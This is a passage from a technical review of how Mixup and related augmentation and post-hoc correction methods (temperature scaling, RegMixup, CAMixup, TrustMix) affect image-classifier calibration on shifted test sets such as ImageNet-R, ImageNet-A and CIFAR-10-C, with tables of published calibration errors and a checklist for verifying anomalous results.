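| *RegMixup*, no scaling | AdaECE | 20.48% | 14.70% | – | 19.13% | – |
| *RegMixup*, temperature scaling | AdaECE | 13.56% | 12.08% | – | 11.24% | – |
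| Bouniot and colleagues, no scaling | ECE | 24.77% | 19.20% | – | – | – |

The papers use different measures, but this can't explain the conflict. For any set of predictions and bins,

$$\text{ECE} \le \text{RMS error} \le \sqrt{\text{ECE}}$$

The upper limit holds because confidence and accuracy never differ by more than 1, so squaring a difference never makes it larger. An ECE of 0.147 therefore allows an RMS error of at most 0.383. Reaching that limit would require a difference of 100 points in some bins and perfect agreement in all the others. Smaller bins add little chance error. With 100 images per bin and an accuracy near 38%, chance would raise an RMS error of 14.7% to about 15.5%. The baseline also has nearly the same figure under both measures, 19.7% and 20.5%.

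Temperature scaling can't explain it either, since Mixup beats the baseline in *RegMixup* even without scaling. Scaling does shrink Mixup's lead, from 5.8 points to 1.5. AugMix has the lowest error of the three after scaling, but before scaling its error is more than four points higher than Mixup's.

The strength of the blending is an unlikely cause. The Mixup network in *RegMixup* used α = 0.1, the mildest setting tried, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not state theirs. But Huang and colleagues used α = 0.2, which blends only slightly more strongly, and got 41.7%. Such a small difference probably would not nearly triple the error on drawings, especially when Mixup still beats the baseline on ImageNet-C.

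The difference in training schedules does match the conflict. Both high figures come from networks that had finished ordinary training and then continued training on blended images, at an initial learning rate of 0.01. The *RegMixup* networks trained for 100 epochs from an initial rate of 0.1. Perhaps Mixup affects an already trained network differently, but this would explain the conflict only if the effect appeared on drawings and hardly at all on corrupted photographs.

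The published figures put limits on how confident the Mixup network of Hendrycks and colleagues can have been. On ImageNet-C-bar it had an accuracy of 45.0% and an RMS error of 13.2%, so its average confidence was between 32% and 58%. On ImageNet-R its accuracy was 37.7%. With an RMS error of 44.6%, there are two simple cases:

- If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was between 58% and 82%.
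- If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was below 18%.

The paper does not report the sign, and a mixture of the two is also possible. Either case alone looks odd for a network whose accuracy differs by only seven points between the two test sets.

Testers can also score ImageNet-R over all 1,000 ImageNet classes or only the 200 it contains, and the accuracy they report hints at which they chose. The baseline's accuracy is 36.2% in the PixMix paper and 36.4% in *RegMixup*, close to the usual figure for 200 classes. Bouniot and colleagues report 22.3% for a baseline that is about as accurate on clean images, which suggests that they scored over all 1,000. Mixup has a lower calibration error than the baseline in both *RegMixup* and Bouniot and colleagues' results, so neither way of scoring seems enough by itself to put Mixup 25 points behind.

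A script could still combine the two by mistake, for example by picking the best of the 200 classes but taking its probability from the softmax over all 1,000. This would lower every network's reported confidence, especially for networks that spread their probability over many absent classes. *RegMixup* describes Mixup networks as tending to spread their probability widely on all images, so the mistake could affect them more than the baseline. There is no direct evidence that it happened.

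A typing error is unlikely, because the high figures appear for two methods in two papers and are not identical. But the papers may share networks or evaluation code, so one fault could have affected both. Hendrycks and colleagues have published a script that supports testing on ImageNet-R, along with the weights of their PixMix networks. Their download page lists no Mixup or CutMix weights, so repeating the test would require training those networks again.

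The cause remains unknown. For Mixup, the lower figures are somewhat better supported, since two groups that trained their own networks both found an improvement, as the results on corrupted images would suggest. The figure of 44.6% is therefore a poor reason to reject Mixup for drawings. The only two measurements for CutMix here are the suspicious ones, so its calibration on drawings is an open question.

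### Lower confidence on drawings

The results of Bouniot and colleagues also show how Mixup helped. On ImageNet-R, their ECE and AdaECE values agree to two decimal places, as happens when a network is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. The errors in different bins then don't cancel, so both measures equal the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, whichever bins are used.

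The direction is almost certainly overconfidence. If their Mixup ResNet-50 were underconfident by 19.2 points, its average confidence on drawings would be only 5%. On ImageNet-A, where the same network gets fewer than 1% of the photographs right, its ECE is 37.9%, and that is only possible with an average confidence of about 38%. Adding ECE to accuracy then gives the average confidence on ImageNet-R:

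| Network | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Baseline | 22.3% | 24.8% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 24.5% | 19.2% | 43.7% |
| ViT-S/16 | Baseline | 15.5% | 35.9% | 51.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | Mixup | 18.2% | 29.3% | 47.5% |

ViT-S/16 is a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Mixup lowers the ECE by 5.6 points for the ResNet and 6.6 for the transformer. Lower confidence accounts for about three fifths of each improvement and higher accuracy for the rest. The improvement resembles Mixup's effect on corrupted images but is much smaller. Both networks trained with Mixup are still overconfident by at least 19 points.

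AugMix, by contrast, seems to improve calibration mainly by raising accuracy. In *RegMixup*, before scaling, it raises accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.9 points and lowers AdaECE by 1.4, so its confidence seems to stay about the same or rise slightly. Most of its benefit on corrupted images also came from accuracy. The benefit on ImageNet-R is small because AugMix recognises few additional drawings.

Hendrycks and colleagues found a much larger benefit from AugMix on drawings, with RMS error falling from 19.7% to 13.2%, although accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. Lower confidence probably explains most of the drop in error. Their version of AugMix lacked the consistency loss and began from a trained network, and either difference might have affected the result.

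PixMix has the lowest error of the four methods in both papers that tested it, but its advantage over AugMix is only 2.2 points in one and 0.8 in the other, compared with more than nine points on ImageNet-C-bar. PixMix's fractals and feature visualizations seem to prepare a network better for unfamiliar noise and wave patterns than for embroidery or cartoons.

### Sketches and new photographs

For black-and-white sketches and newly collected photographs, the main evidence is in *RegMixup*. Its networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and the baseline also used random colour changes in addition to cropping and flipping. A tenth of the clean test images served to fit the temperature and choose settings such as α, and the final test left them out. These are the AdaECE values:

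| Test set | Baseline, scaled | Mixup, scaled | AugMix, scaled | Baseline, unscaled | Mixup, unscaled | AugMix, unscaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean ImageNet | 1.81% | 1.29% | 2.05% | 4.90% | 2.28% | 4.28% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.13% | 4.28% | 3.94% | 9.58% | 6.46% | 3.94% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 14.48% | 15.26% | 14.26% | 22.94% | 18.26% | 21.25% |
| ImageNet-A | 44.90% | 44.63% | 42.83% | 52.30% | 47.41% | 51.35% |

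With temperature scaling, AugMix is the worst calibrated of the three on clean images and the best calibrated on every shifted set, including ImageNet-R. Someone who chose a method by its calibration on clean images would have picked Mixup, which is worse calibrated than the baseline on sketches and slightly worse on new photographs. So calibration on clean images is a poor guide to calibration on these shifted sets, as it was for artificial corruptions.

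Without scaling, Mixup has the lowest calibration error on every set except ImageNet-V2, and that exception is probably a mistake in the reported results. AugMix's error on ImageNet-V2 is listed as 3.94% both with and without scaling, although scaling changes its error on all the other sets. Its equal-width ECE after scaling is 3.97%, so 3.94% is probably the scaled value, copied into the wrong table. AugMix's true unscaled error is probably higher.

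The ranking changes because scaling lowers the baseline's confidence more than Mixup's. The fitted temperature was 1.19 for the baseline and 1.06 for Mixup. Both are above 1, so both networks were overconfident on clean images, but the Mixup network needed less correction. On ImageNet-Sketch, ECE and AdaECE again nearly agree after scaling, so adding AdaECE to accuracy gives a fair estimate of average confidence:

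| Training | Accuracy on sketches | Confidence, unscaled | Confidence, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 24.7% | 47.7% | 39.2% |
| Mixup | 26.3% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| AugMix | 25.6% | 46.9% | 39.9% |

Before scaling, the Mixup network is about three points less confident on sketches than the baseline. After scaling, it is more than two points more confident but only 1.6 points more accurate, so it is worse calibrated than the baseline. On ImageNet-R, Mixup's accuracy advantage of 2.6 points is just enough to keep it better calibrated than the baseline after scaling.

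So most of Mixup's benefit on these sets comes from lowering confidence, which temperature scaling can also do for the baseline. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) similarly reports that Mixup usually makes models "less calibratable" than ordinary training does. The ranking on sketches fits that finding, but the ranking comes from one architecture and one mild setting of α.

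The differences on ImageNet-V2 are too small to support a ranking. The scaled values range from 3.94% to 4.28%, a spread of 0.34 points. With 10,000 photographs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error of accuracy alone is about 0.5 points. The three networks share some of that error because they were tested on the same photographs. *RegMixup* also averages over five training runs, but it doesn't report how much the results vary between runs.

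ImageNet-V2 also harms calibration much less than the sketches do. The scaled baseline's accuracy falls from 76.6% on clean images to 64.5% on the new photographs, while its AdaECE rises by only 2.3 points. Its average confidence must have fallen by at least six points on these harder photographs. On sketches, its accuracy falls to 24.7%, and its confidence doesn't fall nearly enough to match.

### Why every method looks bad on ImageNet-A

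ImageNet-A makes every network look badly calibrated because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues kept only photographs that their ResNet-50 networks got wrong. This kind of selection can make even a perfectly calibrated network look overconfident.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 photographs with 50% confidence on each and gets 500 right. It is perfectly calibrated on this set. If we delete the 500 photographs it got right, its confidence on the rest is still 50% but its accuracy is zero, so its ECE is 0.50. This error comes entirely from the deletion, because the network hasn't changed.

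A different network would get some of the remaining photographs right, so its error would rise less. The rise would be larger if its mistakes were more like those of the filtering network. Results from Bouniot and colleagues suggest that the photographs are especially hard for the kind of network used to select them. Their baseline ViT-S/16 is less accurate than their ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet (69.3% against 76.1%) and on ImageNet-R, but more accurate on ImageNet-A (1.8% against 0.7%).

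With so few correct answers, ECE says little beyond how confident the network is. If $a$ is the accuracy and $\bar{c}$ the average confidence, then

$$\bar{c} - a \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; \bar{c} + a$$

The scaled baseline in *RegMixup* has an accuracy of 2.8% and an AdaECE of 44.9%, so its average confidence is between 42% and 48%. AugMix's AdaECE is 2.1 points lower. This improvement must come from lower confidence, because AugMix classifies slightly fewer photographs correctly.

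The published rankings also differ. Mixup is better calibrated than the baseline in *RegMixup* and in the results of Bouniot and colleagues, where its ECE is 37.9% against 43.0%. Huang and colleagues found Mixup worse than the baseline, with an RMS calibration error of 49.3% against 47.0%. The error was 48.0% for CutMix, 44.0% for PixMix and 43.5% for AugMix. CutMix had the highest accuracy of these five, at 7.2%, but the second-highest calibration error.

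The drop in average confidence from clean images to ImageNet-A is more informative than AdaECE. For the scaled baseline in *RegMixup*, average confidence falls from about 77% to about 45%, so the model is less confident on these harder photographs, even though an AdaECE of 44.9% suggests that its confidence hardly changes.

### Checking a surprising result

A result like the 44.6% for Mixup could come from a real weakness of the method or a fault in the test. The checks below start with those that take the least work. The first two need only published figures, and the next four need the network's saved logits or a few test runs.

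1. **Compare the accuracy with known values.** A standard ResNet-50 gets about 36% on ImageNet-R when it chooses among 200 classes. About 22% suggests that it chose among all 1,000, and less than 1% suggests that the script matched labels to the wrong classes.
2. **Check that the numbers are possible.** The absolute confidence gap can't exceed ECE, and RMS error must lie between ECE and its square root. Then work out the range of average confidence that the reported error allows, as above for the Mixup network, and compare it with the network's confidence on other test sets.
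3. **Print the signed gap and draw a reliability diagram.** These show the direction of the error, which the published 44.6% leaves open, and the bins it comes from.
4. **Test on clean photographs of the same 200 classes.** Use the same script and the same class list. A standard ResNet-50 should get about 92% of these right. If the large calibration error appears here too, the drawings are not the cause, and the class handling is the first thing to examine.
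5. **Recompute the error under both softmaxes.** Apply the softmax once to all 1,000 logits and once to the 200, and each time take the prediction and its probability from the same list. If only one version gives the surprising result, report both.
6. **Run a public baseline network through the script.** An uncorrected ResNet-50 scored over 200 classes should have a calibration error near 20% on ImageNet-R. A very different figure points to the script or to a forgotten temperature.
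7. **Train the network again.** Change one thing at a time: first the random seed, then α, then whether training starts from scratch or from a finished network. For the conflict over Mixup, the starting point is the most useful one to vary, because it separates the two high figures from those in *RegMixup*.

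## Correcting confidence before deployment

Users can correct a classifier's confidence after training, usually with temperature scaling, so Mixup and the baseline should also be compared after this correction. Temperature scaling lowers the confidence of an overconfident baseline, which improves calibration on both clean and shifted images. But if a Mixup network is underconfident on clean images, temperature scaling raises its confidence, which can worsen calibration on shifted images.

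### Temperature scaling step by step

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on clean images that were not in the training set, and save the logits and the correct labels.
3. Pick a positive number $T$, the temperature, and divide every logit by it before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

4. Compute the cross-entropy loss of these probabilities, try other values of $T$, and keep the one with the lowest loss.
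5. Use that $T$ for every image from then on.

Some researchers minimize ECE in step 4 instead. *RegMixup* does so, with temperatures from 0.1 to 10.

Scaling changes confidence but not accuracy. If $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit, the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-(z_{\max}-z_j)/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature $T$ shrinks the softmax terms of all classes with smaller logits relative to the top class's term. A temperature below 1 therefore raises confidence on every image, clean or shifted, and a temperature above 1 lowers it.

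*RegMixup* reports fitted temperatures of 0.73 for a Mixup network and 1.32 for the baseline, both wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. With two classes, a confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a difference of ln 4, or 1.39, between the logits. A temperature of 0.73 increases the difference to 1.90 and the confidence to 0.87, while a temperature of 1.32 reduces them to 1.05 and 0.74.

Suppose a Mixup network is right 87% of the time when its confidence is 80%. A temperature of 0.73 corrects this by raising the confidence to 87%. If accuracy on predictions with 80% confidence before correction drops to 75% on pictures from a new camera, the uncorrected network is overconfident by 5 percentage points and the corrected one by 12.

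In distillation, "temperature" refers to a different setting, one that softens a larger network's probabilities while a smaller network learns from them. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) found that adding Mixup to distillation on CIFAR-100 lowered ECE at every temperature, and that higher temperatures lowered both ECE and accuracy. These results do not measure the effect of rescaling a Mixup network's outputs after training.

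### Mixup and the baseline after scaling

*RegMixup* reports AdaECE with and without temperature scaling on several shifted CIFAR sets. It selected Mixup's α by accuracy, which gave a mild value of 0.3, and fitted all temperatures on a held-out 10% of the clean training images.

| Network | Test set | Baseline, unscaled | Baseline, scaled | Mixup, unscaled | Mixup, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
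| ResNet-50 | Clean CIFAR-10 | 3.02% | 1.45% | 2.87% | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10-C | 17.30% | 12.29% | 11.35% | 10.75% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10.1 | 7.39% | 4.36% | 4.05% | 5.72% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10.2 | 12.24% | 8.89% | 7.72% | 10.59% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10.2 | 11.00% | 8.81% | 6.58% | 7.44% |
| Wide ResNet | Clean CIFAR-100 | 5.30% | 3.84% | 3.60% | 1.98% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100-C | 17.38% | 9.94% | 16.54% | 10.45% |

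The table omits some results that are probably mistakes. For example, the paper lists 7.93% for the wide Mixup network on CIFAR-10-C both with and without scaling, although a temperature of 0.73 should change the result. It also lists 7.47% both with and without scaling for the Mixup ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100-C, the scaled ResNet-50 baseline has the same 19.76% as an unscaled ensemble.

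Temperature scaling helps the baseline in every row. The baseline's temperatures on CIFAR lie between 1.32 and 1.51, so scaling lowers its confidence, which is the correction needed on the shifted images. Mixup's lead over the baseline shrinks from 6 points to 1.5 on CIFAR-10-C and disappears on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-10.2, the ResNet-50 trained with Mixup goes from 4.5 points ahead of the baseline to 1.7 behind.

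Mixup's fitted temperature was 0.82 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so temperature scaling raised the network's confidence. That explains why its calibration error grew on both sets of newly collected images. The error fell slightly on CIFAR-10-C, possibly because that set includes many mild corruptions. If the Mixup network is still underconfident on those, the benefit of higher confidence there may outweigh the harm on the strong corruptions.

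On CIFAR-100, the wide Mixup network was overconfident and had a temperature of 1.09, so scaling lowered its confidence. The 6-point drop on CIFAR-100-C is surprisingly large for such a small correction, so the unscaled 16.54% may be unreliable. The scaled figures seem more reliable because they are similar to the paper's separate ECE results of 9.96% for the baseline and 10.32% for Mixup.

Unscaled Mixup has a lower calibration error than the temperature-scaled baseline in all four shifted CIFAR-10 comparisons, for example 7.72% against 8.89% on CIFAR-10.2 with a ResNet-50. On clean images its error is higher, 2.87% against 1.45%. So it can be better not to apply temperature scaling when the fitted temperature is below 1.

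How often the images are shifted decides the matter. For the ResNet-50 trained with Mixup, scaling lowers the error by 0.70 points on clean images and raises it by 2.87 points on CIFAR-10.2. If a share $w$ of the images resembles CIFAR-10.2, the gain and the loss balance when

$$0.70\,(1-w) = 2.87\,w, \quad\text{so}\quad w \approx 0.20$$

By this rough measure, the network is better left alone if more than one image in five is shifted.

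### Why Mixup networks are harder to correct

Wang and colleagues argue that Mixup networks are worse calibrated than baseline networks, even on clean images, once both have been temperature-scaled. They trained four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, using three values of α, which gave 48 comparisons between Mixup and the baseline. Mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of them before scaling, but the higher ECE in nearly 82% afterward.

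These are their ECE values for the ResNet-110, with α = 1 for Mixup:

| Dataset | Baseline, unscaled | Baseline, scaled | Mixup, unscaled | Mixup, scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 2.43% | 0.75% | 13.8% | 1.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.78% | 0.83% | 10.5% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% | 2.64% | 7.50% | 3.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.7% | 1.36% | 4.98% | 2.26% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, Mixup's calibration error is a quarter of the baseline's before temperature scaling and well above the baseline's afterwards. Wang and colleagues also chose the best possible temperature using the test images, which nobody can do in practice. Mixup's error was still higher, at 1.91% against 1.16%, so a badly fitted temperature is not the reason.

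To find the cause, they trained networks with each part of Mixup alone. Blending only the labels raised the scaled ECE on CIFAR-100 by 1.56 points on average over the four networks. Blending only the images and keeping the original label lowered it by 0.53 points. Blending pairs of the same class, which also keeps the label intact, lowered it by 0.69. The soft labels therefore seem to cause the problem, but they also seem important for accuracy. Full Mixup at α = 1 raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.55 points, while blending only the images raised it by 0.18 and same-class blending lowered it.

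Wang and colleagues explain that soft labels compress the confidences and leave less room for a later correction. An invented two-class example shows how this could work. Half of the images are easy, with an accuracy of 99%, and half are hard, with an accuracy of 80%:

| Network | Temperature | Confidence on easy images | Confidence on hard images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1 | 99.9% | 90% |
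| Baseline | 1.5 | 99% | 81% |
| Mixup | 1 | 88% | 80% |
| Mixup | 0.77 | 93% | 86% |

The baseline is too confident on both the easy and the hard images, and one temperature nearly corrects both. The Mixup network's confidence differs too little between the two groups. At a temperature of 0.77, its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but it is underconfident by 6 points on the easy images and overconfident by 6 on the hard ones. No temperature brings its average calibration error below about 5.5 points, because a single temperature can't restore the lost difference between the groups.

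The real effect on clean images is much smaller than in this example. Averaged over networks, Mixup at α = 1 raised the scaled ECE by 0.10 to 0.51 points, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, many people would accept a 0.10-point increase in calibration error for a 3.55-point gain in accuracy. However, with α = 0.1 on CIFAR-100, Mixup lowered the scaled ECE for all four networks. The experiments include no shifted images, so they do not by themselves explain the losses on CIFAR-10.2.

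Their remedy keeps the blended images but trains on the original labels. For each pair of images $a$ and $b$, the network processes two blends, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If its outputs $f_1$ and $f_2$ were exact blends of the outputs for the two images, simple algebra would recover the output for $a$ alone:

$$\hat{f}_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,f_1 - (1-\lambda_1)\,f_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

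The loss then compares $\hat{f}_a$ with the ordinary label of $a$, and does the same for $b$. When the two weights are close, the small denominator magnifies any error, so Wang and colleagues keep them more than 0.5 apart. Applied throughout the network, the method lowered the scaled ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.53 points below the baseline's and raised accuracy by 3.38 points, nearly as much as Mixup did. The method is promising for clean images but still needs testing on shifted ones.

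### RegMixup: adding clean images to the loss

RegMixup is a simpler change. It keeps Mixup's loss on the blended image and adds the ordinary loss on the clean one:

$$\text{loss} = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x_i),\, y_i\bigr) + \eta\,\text{CE}\bigl(p(\tilde{x}_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\bigr)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, and η sets the weight of the blended image. The experiments use η = 1, so the clean and blended images count equally. A network trained this way regularly gets clean images with full labels, which almost never happens with plain Mixup.

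This also allows much stronger blending. With plain Mixup, a large α hurts accuracy. A ResNet-50 scored 80.3% on held-out CIFAR-100 images at α = 0.3 but 75.6% at α = 20. RegMixup does best with α between 10 and 20. At α = 20, about two thirds of the mixing weights lie between 0.42 and 0.58, so most blends are close to half and half. The network can then learn high confidence on clean pictures and low confidence on obvious mixtures.

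All of RegMixup's fitted temperatures were above 1, from 1.12 to 1.31 on CIFAR. Scaling therefore lowers its confidence, and the conflict between clean and shifted images that affects plain Mixup on CIFAR-10 does not arise. These are the AdaECE values after scaling for the wide residual network:

| Test set | Baseline | Mixup | AugMix | RegMixup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 12.62% | – | 4.56% | 9.08% |
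| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.13% | 4.39% | 3.23% | 2.57% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 8.81% | 7.44% | 8.33% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 9.94% | 10.45% | 12.15% | 7.93% |

RegMixup is the best calibrated on three of the four sets, including both sets of newly collected images. With a ResNet-50, it also beats Mixup on CIFAR-10.1 (2.89% against 5.72%) and CIFAR-10.2 (6.74% against 10.59%), but Mixup does better on CIFAR-10-C (10.75% against 11.37%). RegMixup's advantage is less reliable on ImageNet, where plain Mixup is slightly better calibrated on the drawings of ImageNet-R.

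AugMix has half the calibration error of RegMixup on CIFAR-10-C but the highest calibration error on CIFAR-100-C, even though it classifies more of those images correctly (68% against 59%). The comparison is not quite even, because the AugMix networks did not reach acceptable accuracy with the training recipe that the other methods shared, so they used their original code and recipe instead.

RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long to train as the baseline, compared with 1.2 times for Mixup and almost 4 times for AugMix with its consistency loss.

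### CAMixup: blending only the overconfident classes

Wen and colleagues' method, class-adjusted Mixup (CAMixup), blends images of a class only if the network is overconfident on that class. After every training epoch, it measures accuracy and average confidence for each class on held-out images, then uses these measurements to choose which classes to blend in the next epoch. On CIFAR-10, it applied Mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the epochs and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

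They designed it for ensembles, where Mixup's underconfidence is worst. Averaging the predictions of several networks already lowers confidence whenever the networks disagree, and soft labels lower it further. Most of their tests use BatchEnsemble, a cheap ensemble whose members share most of their weights. The results below are for four members on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, CIFAR-100-C |
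| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 81.85% | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| Mixup | 83.12% | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| CAMixup | 83.02% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| AugMix | 83.57% | 2.96% | 7.1% |
| AugMix with Mixup | 83.77% | 4.19% | 4.8% |
| AugMix with CAMixup | 83.74% | 2.35% | 4.4% |

Mixup more than halves expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted images but more than triples it on clean ones. Adding Mixup to AugMix has the same effects on a smaller scale, raising ECE from 2.96% to 4.19% on clean images and lowering it from 7.1% to 4.8% on corrupted ones. With CAMixup, ECE is low on both, and accuracy is at most 0.1 points lower than with Mixup.

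CAMixup removes Mixup's underconfidence on clean images, yet its ECE on corrupted images is almost the same as Mixup's. If Mixup lowered confidence by the same amount on every image, this correction should increase overconfidence on the corrupted ones. Perhaps CAMixup's selective blending lowers confidence mostly where the network is overconfident. Or CAMixup may be better calibrated than Mixup on mild corruptions and worse on strong ones, with the differences canceling out in the average.

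CAMixup works less well for deep ensembles, which consist of fully separate networks. On clean CIFAR-100, it lowered Mixup's ECE from 9.42% to 5.22%, but the ensemble without Mixup had an ECE of only 2.1%. On CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble with AugMix alone was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.59% on clean images and 3.3% on corrupted ones. Adding CAMixup raised these errors to 1.89% and 4.7%.

Temperature scaling after CAMixup improved calibration further on clean images but not on corrupted ones. These experiments apply CAMixup only to ensembles, so they don't show how it would affect a single deployed network.

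### A penalty for sensitivity to small changes

Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add a penalty to the training loss instead. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the loss on the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data. Finding that worst case exactly is hard, so they approximate it with

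$$\text{average loss} + \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert\nabla_x \ell_i\bigr\rVert^q\right)^{1/q}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $\nabla_x \ell_i$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The exponent $q$ depends on how the method measures distance between distributions. The penalty is large when a tiny change to the pixels would change the loss sharply.

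The penalty was tested with Mixup and with NoisyMix, which blends hidden features as well as images, adds noise, and trains for stable predictions. At α = 1, the penalty lowered the ECE of a PreActResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) on CIFAR-10-C from 12.44% to 7.25% for Mixup and from 20.76% to 7.77% for NoisyMix. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE fell from 11.64% to 9.80% for Mixup and from 21.88% to 12.95% for NoisyMix. Accuracy on corrupted images changed by no more than 1.5 points.

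NoisyMix shows that strong blending can leave a network underconfident even on corrupted images. In a separate set of runs at α = 1, the network classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10-C correctly but had an ECE of 21.2%. Because only 8.5% of predictions were wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 8.5 points of the ECE, so most of it must come from underconfidence.

Those runs varied α with a fixed, weaker penalty. These are the ECE values on CIFAR-10, with the penalized result after the arrow:

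| α | Mixup, clean | Mixup, CIFAR-10-C | NoisyMix, clean | NoisyMix, CIFAR-10-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.52% → 1.12% | 10.14% → 10.98% | 4.48% → 1.74% | 4.17% → 2.65% |
| 0.4 | 11.38% → 2.88% | 10.89% → 7.87% | 10.05% → 8.71% | 9.29% → 7.80% |
| 0.6 | 11.32% → 4.12% | 10.44% → 6.56% | 10.27% → 3.45% | 9.22% → 4.50% |
| 1.0 | 14.70% → 5.95% | 12.57% → 7.47% | 20.39% → 11.08% | 21.17% → 10.72% |

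For NoisyMix, choosing a smaller α reduces calibration error more than the penalty does. Lowering α from 1.0 to 0.2 cuts the ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 21.17% to 4.17% with no loss of accuracy on those images. The penalty at α = 1 reduces the ECE only to 10.72%.

At α = 0.2, the penalty makes Mixup's calibration slightly worse on CIFAR-10-C. The harm is clearer on CIFAR-100-C, where calibration error rises from 8.46% to 10.69% for Mixup and from 4.07% to 5.74% for NoisyMix. The penalty may mainly raise confidence that strong blending has pushed too low. A network trained with mild blending has little underconfidence to correct, so raising its confidence would hurt calibration on corrupted images, as a temperature below 1 does. This explanation is a guess, because Hu and colleagues do not report whether the networks are overconfident or underconfident.

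All the networks are residual networks, and each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. No experiment compares the penalty with temperature scaling, which takes seconds and needs no retraining. For NoisyMix at α = 1, where calibration error is nearly the same on clean and corrupted images, a temperature below 1 fitted on clean images might well remove much of the error on both.

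### TrustMix: less confidence far from the training data

A single temperature treats every image alike. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, propose a correction that depends on how unusual the image is. Despite its name, TrustMix is not a form of Mixup and blends no images. It works on a finished network as follows:

1. Measure the distance $D(x)$ between the network's internal features for the image and its typical features for training images.
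2. Convert the distance into a trust weight $t$ between 0 and 1. A small auxiliary network does this, and its design guarantees that $t$ never rises as the distance grows.
3. Move the logits $z$ towards a fixed fallback $\mu_0$, the average logits on the training images:

$$m = t\,(a z + b) + (1-t)\,\mu_0$$

4. Compute a variance for each logit, shrink logits with a high variance, and apply the softmax.

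Ziomek and colleagues fit $a$, $b$ and the auxiliary network on clean held-out images only. This can work because the classifier tends to do worse on the more unusual clean images. Removing the most unusual images from the fitting set usually hurt results on shifted data more than removing the same number at random. Unlike temperature scaling, the correction can change the predicted class, so a tester must measure accuracy again afterwards.

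They tested it on clean images and at severity 5. The ECE values are:

| Network | Correction | Clean | Severity 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | None | 6.3% | 28.8% |
| | Temperature scaling | 4.1% | 22.5% |
| | TrustMix | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | None | 13.2% | 4.0% |
| | Temperature scaling | 3.5% | 18.3% |
| | TrustMix | 1.7% | 6.9% |

On CIFAR-100, TrustMix is only a little better than temperature scaling under corruption, and the difference is within the uncertainty of three runs. After the correction, confidence is still about 19 points off.

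Temperature scaling improves the ResNet-152's calibration on clean images but more than quadruples its calibration error on corrupted ones. The network must have been underconfident on clean images, because a network already overconfident by 13 points on them would be unlikely to have a calibration error of only 4% under the strongest corruption. The fitted temperature was therefore below 1, which made the network overconfident on corrupted images.

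Mixup may well be part of the reason. Ziomek and colleagues took the ResNet-152 from torchvision, a public library of trained networks, but did not specify which version of the weights. PyTorch's *How to Train State of the Art Models Using TorchVision Latest Primitives* describes the library's newer training recipe, which combines Mixup at α = 0.2, CutMix and label smoothing. Someone who downloads such a network may not know that it was trained with mixed labels.

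TrustMix harms calibration under corruption much less than temperature scaling does, with an ECE of 6.9% compared with 18.3%, and a vision transformer in the same study shows a similar pattern. The uncorrected ResNet-152 has the lowest ECE on corrupted images, at 4.0%. This figure may understate its miscalibration, because each ImageNet test image received one randomly chosen corruption and the ECE was computed over all of them together, so overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. By log-likelihood, which also rewards accurate predictions, TrustMix did slightly worse on the corrupted images than either temperature scaling or no correction.

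### Choosing a model without shifted test data

It is tempting to pick α or a temperature by its result on ImageNet-C, but the result would then no longer predict how the model does on an unfamiliar shift. *RegMixup* makes the same point and selects its settings on clean images only. The following procedure does too:

1. Set aside clean images that the network never trains on and split them in two, one part for choosing settings and one for fitting the correction. Keep all corrupted copies of these images out of the final test.
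2. Train the baseline and the candidate methods with at least three random seeds each. Choose α by accuracy on the first part, since choosing by ECE alone can favour a less accurate network. If several values are equally accurate within the variation between seeds, take the smallest. In the CIFAR experiments of Hu and colleagues, α = 0.2 gave both Mixup and NoisyMix a lower ECE than α = 1 on clean and corrupted images alike.
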